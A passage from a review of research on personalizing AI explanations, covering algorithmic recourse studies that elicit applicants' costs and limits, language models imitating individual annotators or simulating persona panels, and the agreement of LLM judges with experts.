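Some early evaluations had human judges but didn't ask them about their own lives. In *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), three undergraduate research assistants judged plans for 100 imaginary people whose preferences the researchers had specified. Such a test can show whether a plan fits a stated preference, but not whether people can state their preferences accurately.

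Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, compared two interfaces for eliciting users' preferences. The guided interface, inspired by PEAR, showed one plan at a time. Users rated the plan from "Terrible" to "Great", rated how achievable each change was, and could accept the plan or request another. The exploratory interface offered several plans and let users adjust any of 31 features. Twelve university students tried both, each time playing a fictional applicant.

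None of the differences in the ratings was significant, which is unsurprising with 12 people. Their comments are more useful. Several enjoyed the control the exploratory interface gave them, but one said it took too much time and confused her, and another complained about the long list of features. Participants valued the freedom to change the inputs, but none made much use of it. People who spent longer on the exploratory interface tended to like it less, while those who spent longer on the guided one tended to like it more. Because all the participants were playing a role, the study could not test whether either interface revealed a person's real costs.

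Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, came closer to that. They first showed 20 crowdworkers 20 imagined loan refusals, each with two plans, one nearer by plain distance and the other easier according to weights that the researchers had chosen for everybody. Participants picked the second plan only 36% of the time, so plain distance predicted their choices better than the researchers' weights did. People disagreed much as A and B do. One ranked the credit score as the second easiest of five features to change, and another ranked it as the hardest.

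In a second study, 41 people each made 25 such choices in an hour-long interview. This time, Choudhury and colleagues based the shared weights on the rankings from the first study, so the weights were something like a panel's. Most participants chose the plan favoured by those weights only 40 to 60% of the time, which is about chance level. The researchers then fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices to estimate individual weights. In a second interview, participants chose plans favoured by their own weights over plans that were nearer by plain distance 80% of the time.

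This is the best evidence that personal costs predict what real people prefer, but the scenarios were imaginary, with five features, and many participants came through student mailing lists and personal contacts. The study used twenty-five questions, far more than PEAR or ReAP uses, and measured people's choices but not how much effort the personal plans saved.

Choosing a plan on a screen is also easier than carrying it out. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, define the value of recourse as the average of

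(1 if the person follows the advice, 0 if not) × (the benefit of following it).

By this measure, an easy plan has no value if the applicant ignores it. None of these experiments followed real applicants long enough to apply this measure.

### Hard changes and impossible ones

A person may also have limits that no weight can express. Choudhury and colleagues looked for these limits by making a preferred plan gradually more demanding until the participant switched to the alternative or rejected both. One participant would not accept a target credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Another thought that raising their income by more than 20% would require a new job. The researchers classified both plans as within the participant's limits in only 32 of the 369 scenarios, so limits may decide more cases than small differences in difficulty do. In 27 of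 those 32, the person's weights correctly predicted the choice.

Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, examined what happens when people rule out certain changes. They simulated loan applicants who could change, at most, their income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. A program that knew exactly how these features affected one another searched for plans that would work and leave the applicant with a realistic profile.

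| Features the applicant could change | Applicants for whom a plan existed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% |
| 3 | 79.6% |
| 2 | 53.9% |
| 1 | 22.0% |

Asking applicants to rank the changes by difficulty, without ruling any out, left the first figure at 95.9%. But the program still recommended the change they had ranked hardest to 44% of applicants, compared with 61% when it ignored the rankings. If that change was impossible for an applicant, the plan was useless. A system should therefore ask people whether they can make a change before asking how hard it would be.

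This may also be the easier question to answer. In a 2024 study by Koh and colleagues, which Budde and colleagues review, people benefited more from setting limits, which reduced their frustration, than from setting priorities, which increased mental effort. Uth and colleagues (2025), also covered in that review, found that people were more satisfied when they could state their preferences, but that following those preferences did not consistently improve their reactions. The unused feedback in the email experiments had a similar effect.

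For some applicants, accurate answers will leave no workable plan. Budde and colleagues cite the worry that disadvantaged people need recourse most often and have the least time, money and energy to act on it. In a simulation, they gave groups different sets of changeable features and found that recourse took more effort for some groups than for others. An audit that assumed everyone could change every feature would have missed these differences. The researchers suggest that governments or other institutions could share the burden, although applicants would then have a reason to exaggerate their limits.

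### What applicants misjudge and what experts can add

The methods that question applicants assume that people know what a change would cost them. Psychologists have long found that people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take (the planning fallacy). Suppose B expects changing jobs to cost 4, but it turns out to cost 10. PEAR and ReAP would both recommend changing jobs, but B would have done better to follow the shared advice and clear the debt, at a cost of 8. Asking B more questions would not reveal the mistake. A loan officer who has seen many customers try to change jobs might estimate the cost more accurately.

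Choices can also reflect more than effort. One crowdworker preferred to move to a government job rather than request a smaller loan, perhaps because a smaller loan would not have paid for what they wanted. Others looked for lasting benefits, such as a better credit score. The fitted weights therefore reflect what people would rather avoid, which helps in choosing a plan but may not accurately predict how much work the plan involves.

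Applicants may also call a change impossible because they have never considered it. Mario, for example, might not know that his bank would extend his mortgage. In the simulation by Budde and colleagues, losing one of four changeable features reduced the share of applicants with a plan by 16 points, so wrongly ruling out a change can leave an applicant without a plan. An expert can question whether the change is really impossible.

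Experts are also better placed to say how changes affect each other. Advice to raise both income and savings ignores that savings partly depend on income, and an applicant may need a degree before they can get a better job. The order of changes can also affect their total cost, which is 3.5 in one order and 2.5 in the other in a small example by De Toni and colleagues. The researchers drew the links between costs by hand for their experiments. Removing all the links raised the average cost of PEAR's plans from 147 to 173 on the census data and from 100 to 107 on the credit data. Knowing the links therefore helps, but on the census data it reduced the average cost much less than knowing the individual's costs did.

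De Toni and colleagues also suggest that experts or earlier applicants could supply PEAR's prior, just as a panel's average can serve as a starting point. They warn that such a prior may describe smaller groups badly. Applicants from those groups would then have to answer more questions to get equally good advice.

An expert's list of possible changes and an applicant's list of limits will both miss some conflicts between changes. For example, someone might manage longer working hours or an evening course, but not both. Asking about one feature at a time misses this conflict. Asking about complete plans can reveal it, provided the applicant is free to reject them all. The interviewers in the study by Choudhury and colleagues let people reject every plan, but PEAR and ReAP don't include that option.

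## Language models standing in for the people asked

Collecting human input takes a lot of time. One dermatologist in the melanoma project annotated 3,611 images, and participants in one of the loan studies had hour-long interviews so that researchers could estimate their preferences. A language model can answer similar questions in seconds, so instead of asking people, designers have begun to use models to imitate a particular recipient, play a panel of imaginary people or apply an expert's criteria to thousands of explanations.

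The simulated users in the PREF-XAI experiments were random weights in a formula. Language models have learned from large amounts of human writing, so their answers are more likely to resemble what people would say. How much a study tells us about that resemblance depends on what the researchers compared the model's answers with.

### Imitating one person

A model can imitate a recipient only if that person's explanations differ from other people's in some regular way. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, looked for such patterns in two collections of short explanations, each written by four annotators. In the first, annotators explained why they judged that one sentence implied another, contradicted it or left it open. In the second, they rated how close two texts were in meaning, from −5 to 5, and explained their ratings.

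The people in the first collection had different writing habits. One wrote the longest explanations, and another used words like "might" and "I" the most. But two people explaining the same pair of sentences write about much the same things, which makes these habits harder to detect. The researchers turned each explanation, together with its label and the two sentences, into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A classifier trained on these lists identified the writer 41.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

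They then reduced the effect of the content. If e is the list of numbers for the label and explanation, and q is the one for the two sentences, both scaled to length one, they calculated

e − (e · q) q,

which removes the part of e that points in the same direction as q. Accuracy rose to 56.5%. Averaging several explanations by the same person helped much more, because topics change from one explanation to the next and tend to cancel out, while habits repeat. With groups of 50 explanations, the classifier was right 96.4% of the time.

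The researchers used two stages to train small language models to write like each annotator. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on hundreds of the person's own answers. The second, cross-annotator preference optimization (CAPO), used pairs of explanations of the same item, one by the target person and one by somebody else who had chosen the same label or nearly the same score. The other person's explanation was perfectly valid, but it was not how the target would have put it. Training made

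−log [1 / (1 + e^(−β(r⁺ − r⁻)))]

as small as possible. Here r⁺ measures how much more probable the target's explanation has become since the first stage, on a logarithmic scale, r⁻ measures the same for the other person's explanation, and β is a constant. The expression in brackets is the Bradley-Terry formula again, used this time to learn which explanation is more typical of the target. Since the labels match, the model has to learn mainly from the reasoning and wording.

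These are the results for one of the two models on the first collection:

| Way of imitating the person | Chose the person's label | Confidence that a group of texts was by that person | Single text matched to that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the person | 47.2% | 23.9% | 23.7% |
| Written profile | 49.2% | 23.4% | 24.0% |
| Written profile and 50 examples | 54.5% | 49.4% | 28.2% |
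| Fine-tuning | 63.8% | 84.5% | 30.0% |
| Fine-tuning and CAPO | 62.7% | 86.7% | 32.8% |

For the last column, another language model compared each generated text with the four annotators' own explanations of the same item and picked the most similar one. Guessing would give 25% in both of the last two columns. A classifier could therefore attribute groups of CAPO's texts to the right person, but single texts were only slightly more like that person's explanation than anyone else's. Recipients read explanations one at a time, so they might hardly notice the imitation. Single texts were easier to match in the second collection, where CAPO raised the share matched to the right annotator from 51.2% to 56.0%.

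CAPO seemed to improve the reasoning in some cases. In one item, the question was whether "He's a bad lot" implies that he is dishonest. The annotator wrote that bad people can be honest or dishonest. The fine-tuned model's explanation was that he could also be a good person, which misses the point, while the CAPO version kept the annotator's distinction. Two people who judged 50 samples also preferred CAPO to fine-tuning, and fine-tuning to prompting.

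The written profile did almost no better than no information, so systems that describe each user in a paragraph may gain little from doing so. Much larger models made better use of prompts, but they did not imitate individuals better on every measure. A model can also exaggerate a person's habits and become easier to recognize than the person. Chen and colleagues advise against treating easier recognition as more authentic imitation.

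The amount of data required is a bigger obstacle for most recipients. Writing hundreds of explanations takes far more work than the 100 clicks that the film-review system required, and the method cannot imitate a newcomer who has given only a few answers. It could suit a radiologist who uses a system every day, but not an occasional user.

*Fine-Grained Perspectives* describes another attempt to imitate the four annotators in the first collection. Its best system scored 93.9 out of 100 for predicting their labels, compared with 70.5 for an earlier system that did not generate explanations. But the best system's explanations scored only 53.4 for similarity in meaning to the annotators' own and 24.0 for shared wording. A system can therefore predict a person's label and still give different reasons for it.

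The gain in label prediction is also hard to explain. The researchers attribute it to learning from explanations, but in both of their designs, training the part that wrote explanations did not change the part that predicted labels. The test set had only 50 items, and they did not test for significance. One of the printed explanations ends with the system's own label probabilities, copied from its prompt, which no annotator would have written. The quality of the imitation also varied between annotators. Scores for similarity in meaning ranged from 59.6 for the one German postdoctoral researcher to 45.8 for one of the three Chinese master's students. Four people are too few to support conclusions about nationality or education, but the gap shows that a stand-in can represent some people better than others.

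People in both projects explained their own judgements, and nobody asked them whether they would find the imitations helpful to read. Munduku and Negre's experiment gives some reason to think that people's writing can indicate what they need to read. In that experiment, though, sorting sentences directly by a person's profile worked better than giving the profile to a language model.

### Simulating a panel

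*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* trained an assistant on the reactions of simulated people before any real people used it. The assistant offers unprompted help, such as reminders, and does not explain a model's decisions, so the study is only indirect evidence about panels for explanations. The researchers started with 1,000 descriptions of imaginary adults based on US census statistics. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, wrote a week of activities for each one, then played that person and reacted to the assistant's suggestions. This produced about 100,000 training examples.

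In a study where 34 real people each compared ten pairs of replies, they preferred the personalized replies in 62% of comparisons. Those replies were tailored to simulated people whom the participants knew nothing about, so the result suggests that the training made the replies more sensible in general, but not that it predicted what each participant wanted. The researchers treat the figure as descriptive.

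The assistant still had to adapt to individuals, because participants who all cared about timing or tone could want opposite things. In a second experiment, the researchers split the same 34 people into three groups. Those whose assistant adapted after each round of feedback gave higher average ratings for trust and satisfaction than those whose assistant kept to the population's average preferences. With about 11 people in each group, this result is only suggestive.

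Five people also checked 600 of the simulated preferences, rating 67.4% as usable, 24.9% as borderline and 7.7% as unusable. Most of the preferences were therefore plausible, but a rater cannot tell whether real people of that kind would hold them. The simulated lives were also somewhat unrealistic. Work made up 24.0% of the activities, compared with 6.5% for similar people in an official American time-use survey.

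The results depended heavily on which language model simulated the users. With GPT-4.1, the assistant's decisions about whether to interrupt matched the simulated users' wishes 87.5% of the time, compared with 54.6% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40.4% with Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4.1 had also generated the training data, so the 87.5% figure may partly measure how well the assistant had learned how GPT-4.1 simulates users. A designer who tests explanations on simulated recipients should at least use a different model from the one that helped build the explanations.

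Adding more personas did not solve these problems. The assistant improved when the number of training personas rose from 10 to 100, but not when it rose from 100 to 1,000. The researchers suspect the extra personas mostly repeated preferences the assistant had already seen.

A simulated panel that votes on explanations could have a similar problem. Real panel members make partly independent mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but simulated members who all come from one model may share its mistakes. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ, then averaging the answers of n members removes only as much error as averaging those of

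n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent members. With an invented correlation of 0.2, ten simulated people are worth 3.6 independent ones, 100 are worth 4.8 and 1,000 are worth 5.0. The designer would see 1,000 votes and could easily mistake them for strong evidence.

Personas can also turn groups into stereotypes. A persona's age, job and region are the kind of information that barely helped to predict real people's ratings in the experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues. The language model has to fill in the rest from what it has learned about such people in general. If it makes every older applicant ask for simple language, it will exaggerate the difference between old and young and hide the differences among older people. A retired accountant might then get an explanation without the figures. Balancing the personas by age and ethnicity would not help, because each group would still be represented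 by the model's generalizations about it. Both the persona study and Chen and colleagues warn of such stereotypes.

### Applying an expert's criteria

Language models can also select the reasons in an explanation and then judge the result, and Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) used them for both in *iLLuMinaTE*. A neural network predicted whether students would pass an online course, and LIME or one of two similar methods identified the behaviour that most influenced the prediction. A language model then chose which reasons to mention, following instructions based on theories of explanation, many of which Miller had reviewed. One set of instructions was to choose abnormal, recent and controllable causes. Another was to leave out what the student already knew, although nobody had asked the student what that was.

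To test a language model as a judge, the researchers had three experts answer up to eight yes-or-no questions about each of 42 explanations (48 according to the appendix), such as whether the text used the predicted result correctly. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, answered the same questions and agreed with the experts 94.68% of the time. It then judged the rest of the study's nearly 22,000 explanations. The work is also a chapter of Swamy's doctoral thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025).

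Agreement was only 82.22% for explanations that answered the question "Why P rather than Q?" GPT-4o was much stricter than the experts here, perhaps because its instructions ruled out a "yes" for even minor inaccuracies. These explanations also received some of the lowest scores in the full study. Since GPT-4o gave most of those scores, they may partly reflect its strictness.

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, found much lower agreement. They wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had two chatbots answer each one. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to questions in their own field, and GPT-4 did the same for both fields. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60% of the time. The dietitians agreed with each other 75%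 of the time, and the psychologists 72%.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the 94.68%. In the student study, about 91% of all answers were "yes", so a judge that said "yes" to everything would have agreed with similar answers from experts about 91% of the time. The usual correction for chance is

(a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. For the checks, c would be about 0.84 if the experts and GPT-4o each said "yes" 91% of the time. For a choice between two answers it is 0.5, if neither side leans towards one of the chatbots.

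| | Yes-or-no checks | Preference, diet | Preference, mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and experts, uncorrected | 94.7% | 64% | 60% |
| Model and experts, corrected | About 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Experts with each other, corrected | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

*The corrected figures are rough estimates, except for the 0.71, which Swamy and colleagues reported.*

GPT-4o agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other on the narrow checks, but GPT-4 reached only about half the experts' level of agreement on overall preference. The two studies used different models and subjects, but the type of question probably explains much of the difference. A careful reader can usually tell whether a text uses the predicted result correctly, and the experts had spent an hour agreeing on how to apply the criteria. Choosing the better dietary advice requires weighing accuracy against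 clarity and noticing missing warnings.

GPT-4 often overlooked problems that the experts raised. One dietitian objected to an answer that failed to stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 also tended to equate clarity with detail, whereas the experts wanted short answers that would not overwhelm a client. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points in each field.

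GPT-4 agreed with lay people much more often, at 80% in both fields. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this is because developers train such models mostly on lay people's ratings. A designer who uses a language model in place of a dietitian may therefore get an opinion closer to a lay panel's, and lay people in the earlier nutrition interviews never asked whether a diet was safe.

Models newer than GPT-4 and GPT-4o may notice more of these problems, but a more recent comparison was still discouraging. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. A language model's grades differed substantially from the examining committee's. The committee noted that the best models' judgments could look professional to non-experts. The models were reliable at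 narrower tasks, such as spotting missing formal requirements.

### Mistakes that recipients could correct

Narrow checks can miss anything the questions don't cover. Swamy and colleagues print three language models' explanations of the same student's results. The student's number of study sessions in week five was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 described this as low, while Llama 3 praised the student's high engagement. The printed prompt gave no class average, so none of the models had enough information to determine whether 0.09 was abnormal.

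None of the four general checks tested whether the text interpreted the student's figures correctly. The student could have settled this at once by remembering whether they had studied that week, but the system never prompted them for that information.

The test with real students could not reveal such mistakes either. The 114 participants read about predictions that were supposedly about them, so they had no memories to compare with the text. They preferred the language models' explanations to the standard ones 89.52% of the time, but random choices would have given 75%, because three of the four explanations in each set came from language models.

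A designer can save effort without leaving people out entirely. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that language models could eliminate the worst systems and experts could judge the rest. However, a model that favours detail might reject a system that gives short, safe answers before any expert sees it. Experts could guard against this by checking some of the rejected answers.

Statisticians have another way to combine many cheap answers with a few good ones. The designer has the language model judge every explanation and asks real recipients about a random sample, then calculates

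corrected average = model's average over all cases + average of (person's answer − model's answer) in the sample.

Suppose the model accepts 90% of 10,000 explanations. Recipients judge 200 of them and accept 70%, while the model accepts 90% of the same 200. Subtracting this 20-point gap from the model's overall rate corrects for its bias toward acceptance and gives an estimate of 70%. If recipients never accept an explanation that the model rejects, the typical error of this estimate is about 2.8 percentage points. The 200 human answers alone would give an error of about 3.2 points, so the model's other 9,800 judgements add little. They would add more if the model disagreed with recipients less often.

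This corrects the average but does not show which recipients the model misjudges. If the model is right about most people and wrong about a small group, the overall correction will be small and the explanations given to that group will stay poor. The designer can find this out only by asking enough people in the group to calculate a separate correction for them.
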